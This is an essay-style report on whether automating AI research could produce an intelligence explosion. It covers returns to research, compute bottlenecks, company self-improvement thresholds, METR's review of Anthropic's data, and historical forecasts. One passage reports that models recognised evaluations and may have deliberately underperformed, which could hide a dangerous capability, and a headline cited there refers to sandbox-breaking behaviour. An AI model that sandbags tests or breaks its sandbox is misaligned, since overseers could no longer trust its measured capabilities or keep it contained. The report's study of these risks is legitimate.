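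Something other than the number of researchers may well set the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill observe that in Jones's equation an unlimited number of researchers would produce unlimited progress almost at once, whereas real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries in sequence. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold is a very long extrapolation, which makes predicting a fizzle as risky as predicting an explosion. It is also unclear how to count a gain in intelligence. Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, in which case estimates based only on the number of researchers understate the returns.

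Their own forecast of speed shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to their inputs. Using averages from the 2025 estimates, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared. But the average they use for λ, the returns-to-effort exponent, is 1.4, and λ is normally at most 1. A value of 1.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 0.6 and the returns were the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

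### A burst that fades

Even if the sceptics are right about the returns, progress could still be very fast for a while. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers would cause a single large jump in research effort. With returns below 1, the faster pace would gradually fade, but that might take years.

Eth and Davidson give an extreme example in which AI's overall capacity takes three days to double when AI first takes over the research. Returns are 0.9, so each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last. They estimate that capacity now doubles about six times a year, counting software and hardware improvements. In the example, it doubles about 30 times in the first year, which is five years of progress at today's rate. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year.

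Most of the gain comes early. The first 18 doublings, or three years' worth of progress, take less than four months. This is an intelligence explosion by the loose definition, although the feedback never reaches the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and Eth and Davidson call it a fizzle.

The example depends almost entirely on the initial jump. Three days per doubling is about twenty times the current pace, and all of that speedup would have to come from software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent rate of overall progress. A jump of less than twofold would therefore leave progress slower than before, even with AI doing all the research.

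## Whether the last human tasks and scarce computing power hold the loop back

The size of the initial jump depends on how completely AI takes over the research. Millions of AI researchers would achieve much less if they had to wait for people to make certain decisions or for chips to run experiments. These delays also matter to the dispute over whether progress would speed up suddenly when AI takes over the last of the work, or gradually as it takes over more of it.

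### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. If AI does 90 hours' worth of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 10 hours. Research then runs ten times as fast, which is the limit at this level of automation. If AI does 99 hours' worth, one hour is left and the limit rises to 100 times the original speed.

Once human work takes up most of a project's time, speeding up the work AI already does has little effect. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours, and AI can do all but 10 hours of that work. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours. If it works 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours, and any further speedup would save less than an hour. If AI could also do the remaining human work, the 10-hour minimum would disappear.

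Full automation is therefore a sharp threshold if AI takes over those last 10 hours all at once, but it might take them over gradually. If AI halves the human hours every year, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, the limit on the speedup rises from 10 times to 20 to 40, and no single year stands out. Davidson's interval between 20% and full automation describes this gradual case. But if the human hours stay at 10 for several years because AI lacks one skill, research speeds up enormously in one step when AI acquires it.

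### Working around what AI cannot do

Laboratories can reorganise to reduce the human work a project needs, which the arithmetic treats as fixed. Suppose people spend the 10 human hours judging 20 proposed experiments, at half an hour each. AI could try all 20 on a small scale and pass only the best four to a person, who would then need two hours. The limit would rise from 10 times to 50, even though AI would be no better at the judging left to people. The laboratory would use more AI work, and the small trials would probably eliminate a few good ideas.

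Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. At zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an endless supply of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

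*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks with an elasticity between 0 and 1. If AI labour is unlimited and people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, a model of this form gives:

maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, automating 90% of tasks can multiply output by at most 10. If the elasticity is 0.5, the limit is 100 times with 90% of tasks automated and 10,000 times with 99%.

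In the same model, better AI also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks fast enough, acceleration can sustain itself even if the share never reaches zero. When human work is the only constraint, returns to research are 1.2 and the elasticity is zero, Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires the human share to shrink by about 0.83% for each 1% improvement in algorithms. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 0.42% is enough. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude, from what they call indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly.

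If they are right, the automation threshold is not sharp, because acceleration could begin while people still do some of the research, and reaching full automation would only continue it.

### Researchers and experimental compute

*Efficiency vs Capability* leaves out experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. AI companies need a great deal of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest went to experiments and training that did not directly contribute to a released product.

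Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff but buys no more chips. The new researchers might substitute for compute by planning experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early, so the laboratory learns more from each hour of chip time. Or they might add little because they have to wait for the same chips as everyone else.

There is some direct evidence that better judgement can substitute for computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with one high-end chip for up to 40 hours per attempt. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder ran the experiments for everyone. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that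 better judgement replaced more than half the chip time.

Extra thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think at length between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. All eight problems had a quick, reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The problems also all fitted on a single chip, so the results are weak evidence about ideas that researchers can test only on very large models.

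If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute limits how fast research can go. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but a year's progress would take about 12 days, which is easily fast enough to count as an explosion in the loose sense.

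The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weight, lowering the elasticity from 0.91 to 0.67 reduces the ceiling from about 1,000 times to 4 times. The table combines Forethought's case with the earlier arithmetic, assuming equal weights and a fixed amount of human work in each project.

| Research labour that AI does instantly | Speed-up if compute is no constraint | Speed-up if compute is fixed |
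|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 6 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 100% | Unlimited | 32 times |

Scarce compute makes the threshold much less sharp. Automating the last thousandth of the labour makes research about three times as fast if compute is fixed, but removes every limit on its speed if compute is unconstrained.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is the borderline case. Adding labour alone can then raise research effort without limit, but by less than if compute grew too. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, so doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 26%. This is why they divided their estimates of the returns by three.

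### Two estimates from the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from AI companies' past spending. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from chip rental costs. Their only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

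Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. Whitfill and Wu's baseline specification measures how much compute per employee rose as that happened. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

Their alternative specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. With this change, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional large experiments.

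A made-up company shows how the same budgets can support either answer about whether compute can replace labour. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, and the company shifts its spending from staff to compute. Judged by the price of raw compute, this shift suggests that the company was replacing labour with something cheaper. But a large experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, because it uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. That the company still devoted more of its budget to such experiments suggests that it could not do without them.

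Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments never changes, so the data cannot show companies choosing to run more or fewer of them. Their first estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

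If the baseline estimate is right, AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, so full automation could still be a sharp threshold. If the alternative is right, progress would hardly speed up until the company got more chips, even if AI did all the research. Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion in the strict sense would then require progress to accelerate even with constant research effort, which they consider fairly implausible.

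### How large an experiment has to be

The choice between the two specifications depends largely on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. Eth and Davidson argue in a Forethought paper that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to test at the frontier, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms improve the experiments and the leading model in the same proportion. A laboratory whose algorithms become ten times as efficient can run ten times as many experiments on models like last year's, but an experiment as large as its newest model still takes as many chips as before.

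Algorithmic progress so far has helped large models more than small ones, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

AI capability = training compute × the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute

In this case, once algorithmic efficiency has caught up with training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more chips. A shortage of training compute could therefore stop the loop even if experiments needed no compute.

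Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the tests behind this claim covered only one innovation. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

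### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improved the algorithms. If researchers with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, compute would be a weak constraint. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring separately the gains from algorithms and from better training data. An explosion might be less likely if most progress came from data. They acknowledged that a test at the largest scale would need enough compute to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

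By September 2026, apparently nobody had run the randomised experiment with human researchers, or at least nobody had published the results. Cunningham and colleagues, again including Whitfill, still listed it among the data that AI companies could usefully provide. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

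The version with AI labour is becoming practical. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI research agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and lets the experimenter vary that budget while holding everything else fixed. Results are hard to interpret when the experimenter doesn't control how much compute is used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs, even after allowing for differences between agents and models. But the agents chose how much to use, and an agent whose search was already going well may have continued for longer.

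The most useful experiment on the automation threshold would increase AI labour many times over while keeping compute fixed. If the pace of progress soon levelled off, automating the last human tasks would make little difference. If it kept rising, those tasks would be the main constraint on research.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two major machine learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had formerly worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

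The researchers interviewed mentioned compute more often than any other constraint, in 11 interviews, while five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the main difficulty would be telling good ones from bad ones.

One researcher at a leading company believed there is a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, so that human time no longer limits progress. Such an ability threshold would make the automation threshold sharp, because gaining that one skill would end AI's remaining dependence on human work. Another company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" and expected a much more gradual change.

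Most of the milestones they suggested fell short of full automation. Coding ability, such as writing 10,000 lines without a mistake, came up in eight interviews. Demonstrations, such as an AI training a model with very little human help, came up in five. One researcher suggested watching for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. By simple arithmetic, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work to achieve that, unless the laboratory reorganised how the work was done.

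Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand. They may also be more optimistic because their employers depend on investors and because believers are more likely to join such companies.

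The sample was not random, and only about one in seven of those invited took part, so these numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field. The participants' reasons are more useful, especially the common view that coming up with research ideas will be harder for AI than carrying them out.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that AI is gradually improving at designing experiments, which is one part of the harder work. GPT-4, released in 2023, used compute about 3% as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and a series of later models gradually closed the gap. This favours a blurred threshold. However, they did not test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving. They also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so these problems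 may not have required that kind of originality. If frontier research does require it, and AI acquires it suddenly, the last step to full automation could still be abrupt.

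## Whether any threshold has been crossed

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said it had reached one of its own thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies set these thresholds to decide when they need stronger safety measures. The thresholds cover how much AI contributes to research and how fast research is progressing, so a company could reach one without being close to an intelligence explosion.

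### The companies' definitions

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. The April 2025 version has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As a sign of that, OpenAI would accept either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

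Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has two tests. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to "substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cause "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". For the second test, Anthropic looks for a doubling of its overall pace of progress.

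Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also distinguished acceleration from automation in 2025. The table gives all six definitions in short form.

| Threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps each researcher as much as a very capable research engineer would | Partial automation |
| OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast for several months | Ability, or pace of progress |
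| Anthropic, substitution | Could replace the company's research scientists and engineers | Automation |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Doubles the company's pace of AI progress | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Automation |

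None of these is a feedback threshold. The pace of progress comes closest, but it can double whether or not that threshold has been crossed. For example, if AI took over half the work in one step, research would run about twice as fast, but if AI then got no better at research, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

Conversely, a company could have self-sustaining acceleration for years before it met Anthropic's test. In the earlier worked example of a loop above the feedback threshold, software first takes six months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes about 7% less time. The pace would take about 3.7 years to double.

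### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, in which OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement but not Sol. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company, which leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reports the rating, and adds that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

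OpenAI used five evaluations:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program, with the same output.
- NanoGPT asks the model to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve a trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
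- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to train a model on data from machine learning competitions, then ranks the predictions.

Thezvi found a huge jump on NanoGPT, which he took as a sign of how quickly AI goes from little help to very helpful. He thought the five tests gave an incomplete picture but were good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

All five tests measure ability, but the 2025 definition of High concerns how much the model helps researchers, so someone has to judge how ability translates into help. A model might be excellent at shortening a training run and still save a research team little time if the team spends most of its week deciding what to train.

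The comparison with Sol suggests that the High level is not a natural dividing line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model. thezvi also saw very little difference between the two on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score. With the same budget, a laboratory could run several copies of Sol for each copy of Astra. Sol might speed up research more on work that both can do, even though only Astra is at the High level.

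Tests can also underestimate a model's ability if the model recognises them and performs worse than it could. OpenAI found more signs that Astra recognised evaluations than with GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores on some biology tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Deliberate underperformance could hide that a model had reached Critical, though it could not have made Astra appear to reach High.

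Two months earlier, OpenAI had said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a fairly low ability threshold, since people still choose the research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

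### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic measures automation more directly, by estimating the share of its research and development that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used Claude models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution.

A quarter of the work is a large share to reach in five months, but it would not make research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from Claude helping people with the work they still lead. The 26% figure also doesn't show how important each piece of work is.

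Anthropic released its most capable model under two names on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and blocks dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Their shared system card, as quoted in thezvi's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives Anthropic's pace of progress as 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that using the model internally did not double its pace of progress, so the model did not cross the threshold.

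Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling because 32 of its 100 refits of the trend showed the pace at least doubling. He is right about the uncertainty, but most of the refits showed less than a doubling, and the measured acceleration may have causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates, the pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level before AI alone had doubled it, and 2.25 is only just inside Anthropic's interval.

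The dispute soon mattered less, because the day after the release Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an update to its S-1, the document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". It did not claim that any current model had doubled the company's pace.

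In the system card, Anthropic also reports that a change of slope fits its recent gains better than its earlier explanation, a single jump in capability. After a jump, progress would continue at its old speed, whereas a steeper slope means that progress is faster. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the slope to keep getting steeper even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Anthropic has kept adding both, so its trend line can't show what would happen without them.

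### METR's investigation

Most of the evidence about these thresholds comes from AI companies, which choose the tests, run them on their own models and decide what the results mean. They have commercial reasons to appear ahead, but also reasons to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold that would commit them to costly precautions.

The best outside check so far comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR saw data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, it thought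 the true figure for well-defined tasks could be between 1.3 and 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the extra speed must have come from software, broadly defined to include training data. If half of the earlier progress came from software, as Forethought assumes for AI in general, and compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

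METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this number very uncertain. Staff told its researchers that AI mainly assists people and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. However, METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Staff estimates of their own productivity were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The two figures could still be consistent. If staff work takes up about half of a research project's time, and things like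 waiting for experiments take up the rest, making staff 12 times as productive would make the project about 1.8 times as fast.

The acceleration is easier to see in models that the public cannot use. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, includes an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its acceleration threshold already.

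There are three reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index, where Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now about level. A company could double its own pace by adopting methods its competitors already use, without the field speeding up.

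Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR still criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

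Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to his summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, but that progress could speed up further.

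METR saw no evidence of a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### Engineering and research judgement

No company has claimed to have automated all of its AI research. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate research at Anthropic. AI has become very good at engineering, so the remaining gap seems to be mainly in research judgement.

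An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Mediasat reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network drivers. A similar team of copies took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. In both cases, the copies could test their work as they went.

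There is also evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. AI has also found better solutions than people did to a problem in AI safety. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared decisions made during AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had done better half the time.

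*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), a study from outside the companies, reports a less favourable result. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

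Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released better models. Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of the tasks in an internal Anthropic test where each task represents about a month of unpublished academic work. But that test may not measure what the authors judged in the Kirgis study. An AI can complete a month's work towards a specified goal and still produce something a specialist finds unconvincing. A stronger test would repeat the study with current models and many more papers, without telling the authors whether a person or an AI did the work.

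If the automation threshold means automating all AI research, companies have not reached it, though they have passed many lower ones, such as having AI write most of their code. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching that level.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to the feedback threshold by putting numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They set the returns to research at 1. From data on past models, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points, so tripling efficiency would add about seven points. With these values, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. To meet that condition,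 switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

They estimate the actual gain from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card claimed a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop would have to become about 1.8 times as strong to reach the threshold.

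The technologist and author Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop must become roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Since he cites the same model, the difference must come from its inputs. If the other values stay the same, his estimate implies that each point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. Over 16 points, productivity would rise by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 4.

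Naam's range is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the claimed fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They add that research output rises by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one part of research. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. With a 1.4-fold gain, the loop would have to become about seven times as strong, which is within Naam's range.

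The answer also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The table applies the same condition to three of the published estimates listed earlier, again assuming research effort triples every year. The last three columns show how much stronger the loop would have to become, depending on how far productivity rose over the 16 points.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | Fourfold rise | Twofold rise | 1.4-fold rise |
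|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 4.8 times | 9.6 times | 20 times |
| 3-fold | 15% | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 7.3 times |
| 10-fold | 7% | Already past the threshold | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |

With the most favourable numbers, AI research has already crossed the feedback threshold, but those numbers are unlikely to be right because they rely on the fourfold claim. With the least favourable numbers, it is a factor of 20 away. The 9% figure is best read as one point in this range.

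Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain from each point, which doesn't rely on asking staff how productive they feel. They multiply the value of one additional point, measured in extra copies of the same model, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI to do research. Using 2023 estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson, they calculate that one additional point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies.

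If that share is a tenth, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and the loop has to become about 5 to 10 times as strong. This almost exactly matches Naam's estimate. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether to trust engineers' reports of their productivity or companies' spending on AI labour. Spending is better evidence in principle, because companies have a reason to spend the right amount. But it is good evidence only if companies have already adjusted their budgets to what AI can do, and they may lag behind models that improve every few months.

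Newer evidence suggests a stronger loop than Naam supposed. He based his case in September partly on the lack of any signs of acceleration, but METR has since reported that the pace nearly doubled at one company, mostly in models he could not have seen. Cunningham and colleagues also expected the benefit of each additional point to grow, as it had between earlier generations of models. Their 9% is based on an average over more than a year, so the gain from the latest point could be well above 9%.

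Spending on AI labour would be one of the most useful figures for companies to publish, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. If one more point is worth 30% more copies, and returns to research are 1, the loop would sustain itself once just over half of research spending went to running AI researchers. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, the loop would fall slightly short of sustaining itself even if the whole budget went to running them. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the required share would be about a quarter in the first case and about half in the second.

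## Predictions of human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop

Measurements of the feedback loop are still too uncertain to predict when an intelligence explosion would happen. Most published forecasts instead predict when human-level AI will arrive, and they depend mainly on the forecaster's judgement. Researchers have been making these forecasts for about seventy years. All the early dates passed without human-level AI, and sceptics often cite this as a reason to disbelieve current forecasts. The strength of this argument depends on how typical the early forecasters were and what evidence they had.

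### The Dartmouth proposal

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, which is much less than the thinking machine that people sometimes say they expected to build in a few months. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but gave no date for such a machine. They saw the main obstacle as a lack of knowledge about how to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' speed or memory.

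The workshop was a partial success at best. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, reports that participants came at different times, mostly worked on their own projects and did not agree on a general theory of learning. John McCarthy, who led the proposal, acknowledged fifty years later that they had collaborated less than he had hoped. He thought the period had still produced important work, particularly by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theory Machine proved mathematical theorems. That program could count as the significant advance, although its inventors developed it elsewhere.

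### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

Bolder predictions began the next year. On 14 November 1957, Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the talk, he and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.
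- A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

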